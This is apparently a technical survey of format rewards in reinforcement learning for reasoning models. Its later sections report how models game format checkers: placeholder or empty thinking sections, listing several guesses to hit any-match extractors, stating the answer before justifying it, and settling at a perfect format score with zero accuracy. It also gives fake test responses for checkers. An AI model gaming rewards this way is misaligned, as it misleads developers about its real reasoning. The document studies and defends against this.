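The table uses groups of 16 and a batch of 128 questions, which makes 2,048 responses.

| Format compliance before training | Groups with both passes and failures | Expected passes per batch |
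|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 1% | 15% | 20 |
| 10% | 81% | 205 |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 1,024 |

The formula gives the same result for 1% and 99%, but a model that starts at 99% has almost nothing left to learn from the reward. A model that starts at 1% has nearly everything left to learn and few successes to learn from, but each success makes the next more likely, so learning can speed up. The lowest workable starting rate depends on how many responses the model writes per batch. At 0.1%, a batch has about two successes, which may be enough to get started, while at 0.01% most batches have none.

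Research on a different habit suggests that it is hard to train a model to do something it almost never does already. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait", which many reasoning models write before they recheck a step. The base model Qwen2.5-32B didn't write it once in 424,454 sampled tokens. The version that Open-Reasoner-Zero trained from it is far more accurate, but wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Olmo-3-7B already used the word before zero RL, and training nearly quadrupled its rate on grade-school mathematics problems. The parallel with tags is loose, because the models were neither rewarded for writing "wait" nor prompted to write it.

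If a base model already follows the format some of the time, the format reward may dominate training only briefly. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a number game. An answer earned 0 if it was unreadable, 0.1 if it was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was correct. By their account, the 0.1 reward dominated training until step 88. During that time the model learned to stop before the length limit and put its answer in answer tags, and its responses became much shorter. After step 88 it improved mainly by getting more answers right, and its responses grew longer again. They did not run a comparison without the 0.1 reward, so the model might have learned the format just as fast from the reward for correct answers.

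Once a model follows the format consistently, other parts of the reward can stop having an effect too. *Mental-R1* (2026), which trains a model for mental health assessment, multiplies its correctness reward by a weight that favours rarer classes and smaller datasets. All responses to a question have the same weight, so when they differ only in correctness, GRPO cancels the weight when it divides by the standard deviation. The weighting therefore affects training only while the model still makes formatting errors.

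### How the template changes the starting point

The prompt template affects how a base model behaves before training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues tested six base models with R1-Zero's template, Qwen-Math's template (which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer), and no template. R1-Zero's template made the Llama model and both DeepSeek models more likely to answer a question instead of continuing the text. The three Qwen models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B) did best with no template, answering every question.

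The template also had a large effect on the accuracy of the two Qwen mathematics models. These are averages over five benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training included questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt. With R1-Zero's template, the 7-billion-parameter model scored zero on four benchmarks and 0.1% on the fifth. The researchers took only the model's most likely response to each question, so it might still succeed sometimes during reinforcement learning, which samples several.

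The experiments show that a template can disrupt a model, but neither measurement shows how often each model used the tags. A response can answer the question without any tags, and a low score could mean that the model reasoned badly, never finished or put the answer where the extractor couldn't find it.

Reinforcement learning can repair the disruption without a format reward. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompts, rewarding only correct final answers. Given a suitable set of training questions, the model reached an average score of about 40% with every prompt. With R1-Zero's template, it started far behind and needed a broad set of questions to catch up. With Qwen-Math's template, the best result came from easy grade-school problems, which suggests training had less to repair and mainly strengthened what the model could already do.

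A poor match between model and template also makes training look more effective. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero's training raised Qwen2.5-32B from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500, but notes that the base model scores low under the project's template. Hu and colleagues had found that their base models followed Open-Reasoner-Zero's format with high probability. If both results hold for Qwen2.5-32B, a base model can follow a format and still score low under the template that specifies it.

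### Replacing a marker the model already uses

A model's strong habits can conflict with the required format. Qwen Pilot (2026), a research group at Alibaba, ran into this when it applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO. The prompt asked the model to write "Answer:" before its result, but the base model usually marks answers with `\boxed{}`. The group reports "significant syntactic friction" and says a prompt closer to the model's earlier training made its reasoning noticeably more stable.

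In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues measured the same mismatch in four Qwen3 models, which had already been fine-tuned and were tested without further training. On MATH-500, the models' scores with no format instruction were within about two points of their scores with an instruction to box the answer. With DAPO's instruction to end with "Answer:", and an extractor that looked for that word, scores fell by 20 to 42 points.

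Some of the lost answers were correct but still in a box, so the "Answer:" extractor missed them. The next table combines MATH-500 with AIME 2024 and 2025, weighted by number of questions. The fourth column adds these correct answers back.

| Model | Box instruction | "Answer:" instruction | "Answer:" plus missed boxes | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7% | 35.6% | 53.7% | 46% |
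| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 55.2% | 64.8% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1% | 48.5% | 52.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1% | 48.4% | 51.1% | 10% |

The larger models were better at no longer boxing their answers, but they still lost more than 27 points. Sang and colleagues attribute the rest of the drop to worse reasoning under the unfamiliar instruction, but part of it could come from the scoring. Their program for boxed answers accepted equivalent expressions, while the one for "Answer:" required an exact match, so it could reject 0.5 when the reference was 1/2. Such rejections are unlikely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers, yet scores fell steeply there too. Qwen3-32B dropped from 20.8% to 5.6% on AIME 2025. Some of the drop therefore probably does come from worse reasoning, though each AIME set has only 30 questions.

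A format reward can presumably replace one answer marker with another if the model sometimes uses the new one. The DAPO model in Lyu's comparison, which rarely boxed its answers unless asked, may be an example, if training had taught it to write "Answer:" instead. But if a program reads the answers, it's easier to make the program accept the model's usual marker, and then no reward is needed to change it.

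### Starting the response with the tag

Another way to raise compliance is to end the prompt with the opening think tag, so that the model only has to continue. Suppose a base model writes the opening tag in 5% of its responses and, once it has done so, completes the rest of the layout 40% of the time. Its compliance is 2%, and only 28% of groups of 16 contain a success. With the tag already in the prompt, compliance rises to 40% and almost every group has both successes and failures. (The real gain could be smaller, because the responses in which a model opens the tag unprompted may be the ones in which it was most likely to finish properly.)

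*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of training on logic puzzles, ends its reinforcement learning prompt this way to encourage the model to think before answering. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that this ending was particularly helpful in getting the model to follow the format. For one set of puzzles, they also included a worked example in the prompt, which made training more stable.

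The first few words of a response can affect whether its answer is correct. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives an example in which Olmo-3-7B-Base was asked to compute ⌈3.6²⌉ − ⌈3.6⌉², which is 13 − 16 = −3. All four of the model's ordinary responses were wrong. When the researchers started the response with a short cue ending in "Okay", all four were right, with no training. The version trained with zero RL got 9 of 16 right. This is a single problem, but an opening think tag might work as a similar cue if the model's pre-training text included reasoning between such tags. In that case, an experiment that adds the tag to the prompt would change the reasoning as well as the format.

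When the opening tag is supplied, a format reward still has to teach the model to close its thinking, mark the answer and stop. If a long response hits the length limit, these are the steps it is most likely to miss.

### Teaching the format with examples first

Supervised examples can teach a layout that the base model never produces. *PreferThinker* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL to judge which image a particular user would prefer and to score each visual element separately. In the paper's example, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone gave total scores but not the separate scores or the required format. Supervised training beforehand fixed both problems.

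*InftyThink+*, which splits long reasoning into rounds, adds new special tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark summaries and earlier rounds. A model has never seen these tokens in pre-training, so it would probably almost never write them unprompted, and a reward would have nothing to reinforce. *InftyThink+* first fine-tunes the model on about 114,000 existing reasoning examples converted to the new layout. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers reached in fewer rounds, with no separate format reward.

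Supervised training is also common when a reward could probably teach the format. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a model to write grading criteria before its response, with separate tags for the criteria and the response. The base model missed the format in about 20% of samples, so the researchers trained it on supervised examples first to avoid spending too many reinforcement learning steps on the format. At 80% compliance, about 97% of groups of 16 samples would include both successes and failures, which would have given a format reward enough variation to train on. The supervised examples came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and may have improved the criteria as well as the format.

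The examples can do harm if the reasoning in them is poor. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) compared training with and without a supervised stage, starting from Qwen2.5-VL:

| Training | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Supervised examples only | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

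The researchers argue that modern base models gain little from being taught an output format this way. The lower scores are probably due more to the reasoning in the examples, which the researchers describe as often noisy when collected at scale, than to the tags. Examples made from the model's own correct responses would avoid importing another model's reasoning.

After a successful supervised stage, the model follows the format close to 100% of the time, so a format reward mainly prevents it from drifting. That may still be useful over thousands of steps, particularly if the limit on response length changes.

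### Thinking tokens built into the chat template

Many recent models have thinking markers built into their chat template, the fixed layout that separates a user's messages from the model's. Each marker can be a single token, so the model can't misspell it, and the software can insert the opening marker. The model may still fail to finish its thinking, even if it always starts in the right place.

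*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trains a model to predict and explain its own behaviour, with its reasoning in an "analysis" channel and its answer in a "final" channel. In 7 of 12 training runs, the first recorded response earned nothing because the model used up its token budget while still reasoning. By step 150, all 12 runs produced readable answers. According to the paper, the format bonus alone was enough to establish this change and accounts for most of the increase in reward in those seven runs.

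Despite its built-in channels, this model learned a lot from a format reward, namely to finish its responses within the token budget. The reward for correct answers also encourages this when some finished responses are right. Another remedy is a larger budget. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open models, lists a longer response limit (16,000 tokens instead of 12,000) as one of the main reasons version 3.1 of its zero RL model improved on version 3.0.

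### What recent training reports say

Developers still use format rewards, even for models that probably need little help following the format. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral requires each response to start with a think tag and contain exactly one pair. Mathematics responses must also have a boxed answer, and programming responses a marked code block. A response that breaks any rule gets 0 and is not graded further, while one that follows them all gets 0.1 and is then graded. A correct answer that breaks a format rule therefore scores lower than a wrong answer that follows them all. That is a reasonable risk with a model that usually follows the format, but a model that never did would get no credit for correct answers.

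Ant Group's *Ring-Zero* kept its format reward throughout training, including a second round of reinforcement learning in which it probably had little effect. After the first round, the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on the trained model's shortest correct responses, with redundant passages removed. Those responses presumably already had the required layout, since the first round had rewarded it. If so, the model already followed the format most of the time when the second round began, and the format reward would have cancelled out in most groups.

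*Ring-Zero* uses a format reward, but *InftyThink+*, which shares several authors with it, does not. The difference makes sense because *InftyThink+* first teaches the model its layout with examples, whereas *Ring-Zero* starts from a base model without examples.

The R1-Zero pattern is also still common in smaller research projects. *Audio-R1* (October 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to train a model to reason about sound. It adds a weighted format reward to the accuracy reward and requires both think and answer tags. Continued use is weak evidence that the format reward helps. The reward has almost no downside when compliance is already high, so developers have little reason to test whether they could remove it.

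### Varying the starting point

A direct test would apply the same format reward to models with different initial rates of compliance, say 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, and compare each with a run that had no format reward. It would be best to use six versions of one base model, because unrelated models that follow formats well may also be better at mathematics. To make these versions, researchers could add tags to the base model's own responses, keeping correct and incorrect ones in their usual proportions, and fine-tune on different amounts of this material. They could also fine-tune a control version on the same responses without tags, to check whether the fine-tuning itself changed accuracy.

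Testing whether a base model already follows the format requires separate compliance rates for opening the thinking tag, closing it, marking the answer and stopping, because a single overall rate could hide a model that does three of the four perfectly. Estimating low rates also requires large samples. If none of 2,000 responses passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

If the reward works only by teaching the format, its benefit should be small when the base model follows the format 0.1% of the time, largest somewhere in the middle and close to zero at 99%. A benefit that persisted at 99% would mean that preventing rare format errors matters more than the arithmetic suggests. If the reward raised compliance but not accuracy at every starting rate, it would be useful only for consistent formatting. If the model trained without a format reward learned the layout just as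 quickly from rewards for correct answers alone, even starting at 1%, the format reward would be unnecessary for that model and task.

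## How models collect the bonus without reasoning

A model can earn the format bonus without reasoning, because the usual check looks for tags and ignores the text between them. An empty thinking section gets the same bonus as a page of careful reasoning. In the standard recipe, only the accuracy reward encourages reasoning, and only where reasoning makes a correct answer more likely.

### Seven behaviours in Logic-RL

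*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways its models got around the format. The models were trained on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave whose statement was true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

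A program can generate any number of these puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and can make them harder by adding characters or more complex statements. The researchers used fewer than 5,000, with three to seven characters. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, has 7 billion parameters and was already instruction-tuned. The prompt was close to R1-Zero's, with the same two pairs of tags and sample text, "reasoning process here".

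Under the early rules, the model consistently exploited gaps in the reward. Later rules required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. The right-hand column below is inferred from that tag requirement and shows which behaviours it would catch on its own.

| Behaviour | Would the tag rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| Skipping the thinking and answering directly | Yes, if the think tags are missing |
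| Reasoning inside the answer tags | No |
| Guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning | Only if each guess has its own answer tags |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | No |
| Arranging a correct answer so that the program can't extract it | No, but the answer score falls |
| Going back to thinking after answering | Yes, if the model opens a new thinking section |
| Repeating the question, or writing a phrase like "thinking process here" | No |

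Some of these behaviours aren't really cheating. A model gains nothing by making a correct answer unreadable, and one that returns to thinking after it answers may be correcting a mistake. Xie and colleagues don't report how often each behaviour occurred or compare training under the early and final rules, so their list doesn't show how much these behaviours matter.

The revised rules also require the thinking to include genuine reasoning, but Xie and colleagues don't fully explain how they checked this. A list of banned phrases would catch "thinking process here" but not a paraphrase, and a comparison with the prompt would catch a copied question but not other filler. Their description of the final system as "nearly unhackable" is hard to assess without those details.

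The format score is 1 or −1. The answer score is 2 for a full match, −1.5 for a mismatch, and −2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. The program checks the answer only after the format has passed, so a badly formatted response presumably gets −2 for its answer:

| Response | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct format | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
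| Unreadable answer, correct format | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Any answer, broken format | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A right answer in a broken format therefore scores lower than a wrong answer in a correct format. The same was true under the strict rule that harmed training in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. In this case the model learned anyway, and its base version had nearly the same training curves. Ending the prompt with the opening think tag, which the researchers recommend for base models, may have helped.

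The results suggest that the trained model did reason. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%, and its responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 training steps. On seven-character puzzles, accuracy rose from 2% to 80%. Guessing can't explain that, because each character is either a knight or a knave, so a random guess at all seven is right one time in 128. The choice of task may have discouraged empty thinking as much as the format rule did, because guessing succeeds far less often on these puzzles than on a four-option multiple-choice question, where it is right a quarter of the time.

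### Six fake responses

Testing a format check on deliberately bad responses shows what it would let through. Here are six answers to "What is 17 + 25?" that break the spirit of the format:

| Fake response | Between the think tags | Between the answer tags | What else is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking | Nothing | 42 | |
| Placeholder thinking | reasoning process here | 42 | |
| Two answer blocks | I'll guess. | 41 | A second answer block contains 42 |
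| Reasoning in the answer block | See below. | 17 plus 20 is 37, and 5 more makes 42. | |
| Missing closing tag | Easy. | 42 | The thinking section never closes |
| Text after the answer | Easy. | 42 | The response continues: "Next, what is 18 + 26?" |

The next table shows how five types of checker score them, assuming that the line breaks suit each one. TRL's checker and the search for both sections anywhere in the response work as described earlier. The whole-response pattern, from *CLR-voyance*, requires the response to start with the opening think tag and end with the closing answer tag. The tag count is the *PrAg-PO* version, which gives a quarter of a point for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. The last column applies only the tag rule from *Logic-RL*.

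| Fake response | TRL | Search anywhere | Whole response | Tag count | Once each, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Placeholder thinking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two answer blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Reasoning in the answer block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing closing tag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Text after the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Responses with empty thinking, placeholder thinking or misplaced reasoning earn the full bonus from every checker because all their tags are in order. The whole-response pattern also accepts two answer blocks, because it allows any text, including more tags, between the first opening answer tag and the last closing one.

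Scoring the tags in more detail doesn't stop a model from collecting the bonus without reasoning. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) adds a third section for perception and scores the tags, their order, and the start and end of the response separately. Each of the six tags adds 0.5 if it appears exactly once and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. This distinguishes a nearly correct layout from a very wrong one, but a response with three empty sections would still get the maximum format score.

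A checker can also require some text in the thinking section. PyTorch's code for the Countdown number game records a thinking score of 1 for any non-empty text, so the placeholder would still score 1. *CLR-voyance* gives no credit for clinical content if the reasoning or answer is empty or trivially repetitive. But that rule covers only the clinical score, so such a response could still earn 2 of the 3 available points from its tags.

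*CLR-voyance* also describes an optional reward for signs of reasoning. It counts features such as numbered steps, bullet points and transition words in the thinking section and gives the full reward for three, so a model could earn it with three bullet points that contain no reasoning.

A minimum length would exclude short placeholders, but a model could meet it with filler. Xie and colleagues compared two runs from the same base model that differed in settings and puzzle difficulty. Responses in one run kept getting longer with no gain in accuracy, while those in the other became slightly shorter as accuracy improved.

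Researchers can instead look for signs of padding after training. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* compared the correct and incorrect responses of a model trained on grade-school mathematics. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and incorrect ones 5.51. The correct responses also had a higher density of arithmetic steps (0.63 against 0.51), so the extra lines probably contained work and weren't just padding.

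Misplaced text is easier to catch when researchers know exactly where it shouldn't be. The Prolog project *From Reasoning to Code* requires a program and a query in separate blocks. The reward drops by 0.5 if the model puts the query inside the program block, where it could cause an error when the code runs. This works because a query has a recognisable form. It is much harder to write a rule that distinguishes reasoning in an answer block from a legitimately detailed answer.

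Fake responses like these six can serve as unit tests, which are small checks that a program behaves as intended. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on training models that handle images and text, recommends writing unit tests for each subject's reward and refining the reward when a test fails. The tests should reflect what the model writes in practice. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied answer checkers that each accept one particular wrong answer, and varied how many of 64 questions shared the same accepted wrong answer. It advises checking whether the model already gives those wrong answers across questions. Developers should also check whether the model already writes placeholder thinking, since one phrase can earn the bonus on every question and the prompt may supply it.

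### When a response contains two answers

Duplicated answer tags are mainly a problem for the answer extractor, which has to decide which answer counts. Suppose again that the correct answer is 42:

| Answers, in order | First match | Last match | Any match | Reject duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 41, 42 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 42, 41 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 41, 42, 43 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

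A last-match rule lets a model correct itself. It also discourages the model from inventing and answering another question, because the extractor would then take the answer to the invented question. A first-match rule ignores everything after the first answer, so it neither rewards corrections nor penalizes extra text. Neither rule rewards a list of guesses more than a single guess, because only one entry counts.

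Public code often uses the last match. A Countdown reward from Oumi, an open-source platform for training models, keeps only the last line of the response and takes the last pair of answer tags on that line, so a response that adds a remark on a new line after its answer would earn nothing. In strict mode, Oumi's reward for grade-school mathematics takes the last number that follows `####`. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* defines a function called `last_boxed_only_string`.

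An any-match rule rewards guessing because every extra answer adds another chance to match. If a model puts a 50% probability on 42, 20% on 41 and 15% on 43, answering only 42 earns the accuracy reward half the time, but listing all three earns it 85% of the time. On a four-option question, listing every option always earns it. GRPO would reinforce listing guesses most strongly on hard questions. If the only successful response in a group of eight is a list of guesses, its advantage is 2.65, the same as for a lone correct solution.

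Few people would deliberately write an any-match rule, but a lenient extractor can have the same effect. PyTorch's reward for grade-school problems has components named `reward_right` and `reward_contained`, and the second name suggests that a response gets credit for merely containing the correct answer.

The closest documented case comes from *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, the June 2026 study that also reported the format-only run whose accuracy collapsed. The study's lenient extractor could accept the correct number even if it appeared only in the working. The study compared three extractors on 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and used a Claude model to identify each final answer. Of the answers the Claude model identified, 140 were correct.

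| Extractor | Correct answers credited | Wrong answers credited | Correct answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 135 | 57 | 5 |
| Last number | 128 | 5 | 12 |
| Answer tags only | 44 | 2 | 96 |

Three in ten of the responses that the lenient extractor accepted were wrong. After 100 steps of training with it as the reward, accuracy had risen from 37.7% to 49.8% by the lenient measure, but only from 25.8% to 33.5% when the last number in the response was taken as the answer. The gap grew from 12 points to 16. The model may have learned to mention more candidate numbers, but the change could also be noise. On a separate test of 50 questions, the Claude judge scored the model at 46% both before and after training. The model therefore didn't resort to just listing guesses, at least within 100 steps and on one random seed. It did mostly stop using answer tags, which earned no extra reward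 under this rule, and format compliance fell from 39% to 6%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a clearer example of the same incentive in a different task. A model learned to write critiques, and the reward at first measured how much of a human critique they covered. The reward did not penalize unnecessary critiques, so the model wrote far too many, and its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. The researchers also tried a measure that accounted for the extra critiques, but in long runs the model began repeating identical ones. They then had the program that compared the critiques check for repetition first.

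Guesses can also appear in the thinking section. One of TRL's accuracy rewards excludes them by scoring only the text after the closing think tag. In an example from Mintlify's guide, a response with a correct boxed answer but no closing think tag scores 0.

A stricter option is to reject any response with more than one answer. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an extractor that returns nothing unless the response has exactly one box. This removes the reward for listing guesses, but it also denies the reward to a model that boxes an intermediate result or corrects its answer in a second box.

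Verma adopted this rule after a flawed evaluation in which Qwen3 used up its 512 tokens before reaching a boxed answer, and the extractor took a number from the working instead. When Verma raised the token limit, switched off thinking and accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% and its base model 89.5%.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

A thinking section can contain relevant text but not the reasoning that led to the answer. *Med-RLVR* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on medical multiple-choice questions and divided its behaviour during training into six stages. The model failed to follow the format at first, but by the third stage it did so fully and reasoned more concisely. In the fourth stage, which the paper calls "Direct Answer Hacker", the thinking became much shorter. The model might begin this section by stating that the correct answer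 was C and only then explain why.

An explanation that follows the answer can't have helped the model choose it. It could still expose a mistake, but that would help only if the model then changed its answer. None of the checkers in the table would detect this, because the response has all its tags and the thinking is about the question.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to penalise this behaviour. In one of their examples, the question is about a man with itchy, watery eyes, and the entire thinking section is a sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. Their method works as follows:

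1. Write a list of stock phrases that give away an answer, such as "the correct answer is".
2. Use a language model to turn each phrase, and the whole thinking section, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Find the phrase that is most similar to the thinking section.
4. If the similarity is above a threshold, subtract it from the reward, multiplied by a chosen weight.

The reward also subtracts a fixed amount if too many words come before the opening think tag, to stop the model from reasoning outside the think tags. The paper reports less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with its baselines.

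The method measures how much a thinking section resembles an announcement, not whether it contains reasoning. "Reasoning process here" might escape the penalty because it announces nothing. A long thinking section that gives the answer first and then justifies it might also escape, because most of the text is explanation. The penalty seems best suited to the one-sentence case that prompted it.

The example of reasoning outside the tags is less clearly a case of hacking. The model starts working through the options with no think tag, then keeps repeating a garbled phrase about the patient's symptoms. This looks more like the repetition seen in the Qwen mathematics models than a way to earn reward.

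A model can also reason where it is not supposed to. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) concerns hybrid models, which can either think before answering or answer directly to save time. If training rewards such a model for producing the direct-answer marker, the model can produce the marker and then reason in the answer. Limiting the length of direct answers would catch some of this, but a single limit high enough for hard questions leaves room for hidden reasoning on easy ones.

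### A perfect format score and no correct answers

According to Verma, the problem people report most often in community threads is a format reward of 1.0 with an accuracy of exactly zero. They ask whether it's a bug, and Verma answers that the incentive is working as written. No measured run backs up these reports, but the arithmetic shows how this could happen.

Let $w$ be the format reward, $q$ the probability that a response keeps its layout, and $p$ the probability that a well-formatted response is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and the extractor reads only well-formatted responses, the average reward is

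$$q\,(w + p)$$

Long reasoning may raise $p$, but like the requests for frames in *FrameThinker*, it adds chances to break the format, which lowers $q$. The numbers here are invented:

| Question and response | $q$ | $p$ | Reward if $w = 1$ | Reward if $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, long reasoning | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.135 |
| Hard question, immediate answer | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
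| Impossible question, long reasoning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Impossible question, immediate answer | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

On the hard question, answering immediately earns more than reasoning only when the format reward is large. If the model has no chance of being right, answering immediately earns more whatever the weight of the format reward. Once every response has the right format but a wrong answer, all the advantages are zero, so the run stays at a format score of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero.

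A Stanford student project, the *CS224R Report*, describes a similar outcome on Countdown. When the game used five numbers rather than fewer, the reward under one reinforcement learning method collapsed to roughly the amount given for format alone. Another method, which encouraged a broader search for solutions, still improved on the starting model. This fits the idea that a model ends up earning only the format reward when it rarely finds a correct answer.

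A format score that rises before accuracy isn't a problem in itself. In a forum post titled *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a user training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reported that the format reward quickly rose to nearly 1 and accuracy then began to improve. The format reward levelled off at about 0.96. The user suspected that once all four responses to a question had the right format, the format reward stopped having any effect, and a penalty for moving away from the original model pulled the model back toward its original behaviour.

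A Chinese-language log of attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with small models, *R1-Zero(GRPO)的复现实验记录,踩坑问题(小模型)*, reports a similar sequence. At first the base model learned to earn the format reward and its responses became shorter. The format score usually peaked when the responses were shortest. Responses then returned to a normal length and the answers improved. In a later stage, the responses in some runs became repetitive and much longer. If training had stopped at the end of the first stage, the results would have looked like the case Verma describes.

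Verma's remedy is to give the format reward only when the answer is correct. This removes the reward for correctly formatted wrong answers, but a model that is always wrong then receives no signal, so it needs easier questions or supervised examples first.

### What stricter rules cost

Adding rules to close loopholes can damage training. *PrAg-PO* tested a format reward meant to stop a model from writing gibberish after its answer. A response earned 1 if it had a boxed answer with no more than 70 characters after the last box, and 0 otherwise. The researchers found that this reward could cause early collapse and much lower performance, though they give no figures. In their experience, simple rewards that add up points for individual tags often worked best, and more complicated conditions could reduce accuracy. They didn't need to check the order of the tags, because the model learned the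 right order without that check.

The paper doesn't explain in detail why the 70-character limit did harm. The limit may have penalised useful text. For example, a model would lose the whole bonus if it followed a boxed 42 with "To check, subtract 25 from 42, which gives 17, the first number in the question", which has about 80 characters.

The rule also had a loophole, because it measured trailing text from the last box. A model could write a page of gibberish, repeat its boxed answer at the end and still earn full marks. *Ring-Zero* stopped trailing text with a stricter rule, but on a far larger model and with a closing answer tag to mark the end. Such a limit therefore doesn't always cause collapse.

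A strict pattern can also leave a model with no format reward to learn from. In the Chinese training log, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy and response length rose while its format reward stayed low and even fell. Some of its responses contained the tags but failed to match because the pattern allowed nothing before, between or after the two sections. One response answered a problem about zeros in a large number and then went on to convert cubic yards to cubic feet. Giving partial credit for each correctly placed tag helped, as did accepting the sections anywhere in the response.

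The problem returned with a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which tended to put a line break between the two sections. The author changed the pattern to require the line break, but the base model did better without it. In a later comparison, the base model scored higher without a required format reward, although the author thought the training might have been too short to tell.

A strict format can restrict which models researchers can use. Xie and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it tended to write Python code blocks, which often broke their format. They removed the system prompt and penalised certain kinds of markup, but couldn't fully fix the problem, so they chose a different model.

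An equally strict final evaluation can mark correct answers wrong. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* rescored its trained models with an extractor that could look for numbers anywhere in the response. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.0 points for the five models trained with large combinations of rewards, and by 9.2 points for a model trained with three rewards. That model gained more because it often reasoned correctly but put its answer in the wrong tag.

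## Whether an empty thinking section costs accuracy

A model that leaves its thinking section empty may be collecting the format reward while skipping reasoning the task needs. It may also have learned that the task needs no written reasoning, just as most people would name the capital of France without writing out any steps.

The format reward is the same whether or not an empty thinking section costs accuracy, because the response doesn't reveal what the model would have answered if it had reasoned first. The accuracy reward helps detect that cost only while some responses still contain reasoning. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so once they all have empty thinking sections, there is no reasoned response to compare them with.

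### Choosing among finished solutions

*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of placeholder thinking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each mathematics problem. A smaller base model then read the problem and all five solutions and gave a final answer. Its prompt specified think and answer tags and included the sample text "reasoning process here". The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

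Responses quickly became shorter during training, and the thinking section often just repeated the sample text. In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The model repeated the sample text and answered 195000. The correct profit is $70,000, because the house is now worth $200,000 and Josh has spent $130,000. One of the five solutions had applied the 150% to the $130,000, which gives $195,000, so the model had probably copied that mistake.

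Qi and colleagues also trained a variant whose prompt asked only for an answer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with either five or ten solutions to read:

| Model size | Thinking prompt, 5 solutions | No thinking, 5 solutions | Thinking prompt, 10 solutions | No thinking, 10 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 1.5B | 51.3% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 51.7% |
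| 3B | 55.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 55.4% |

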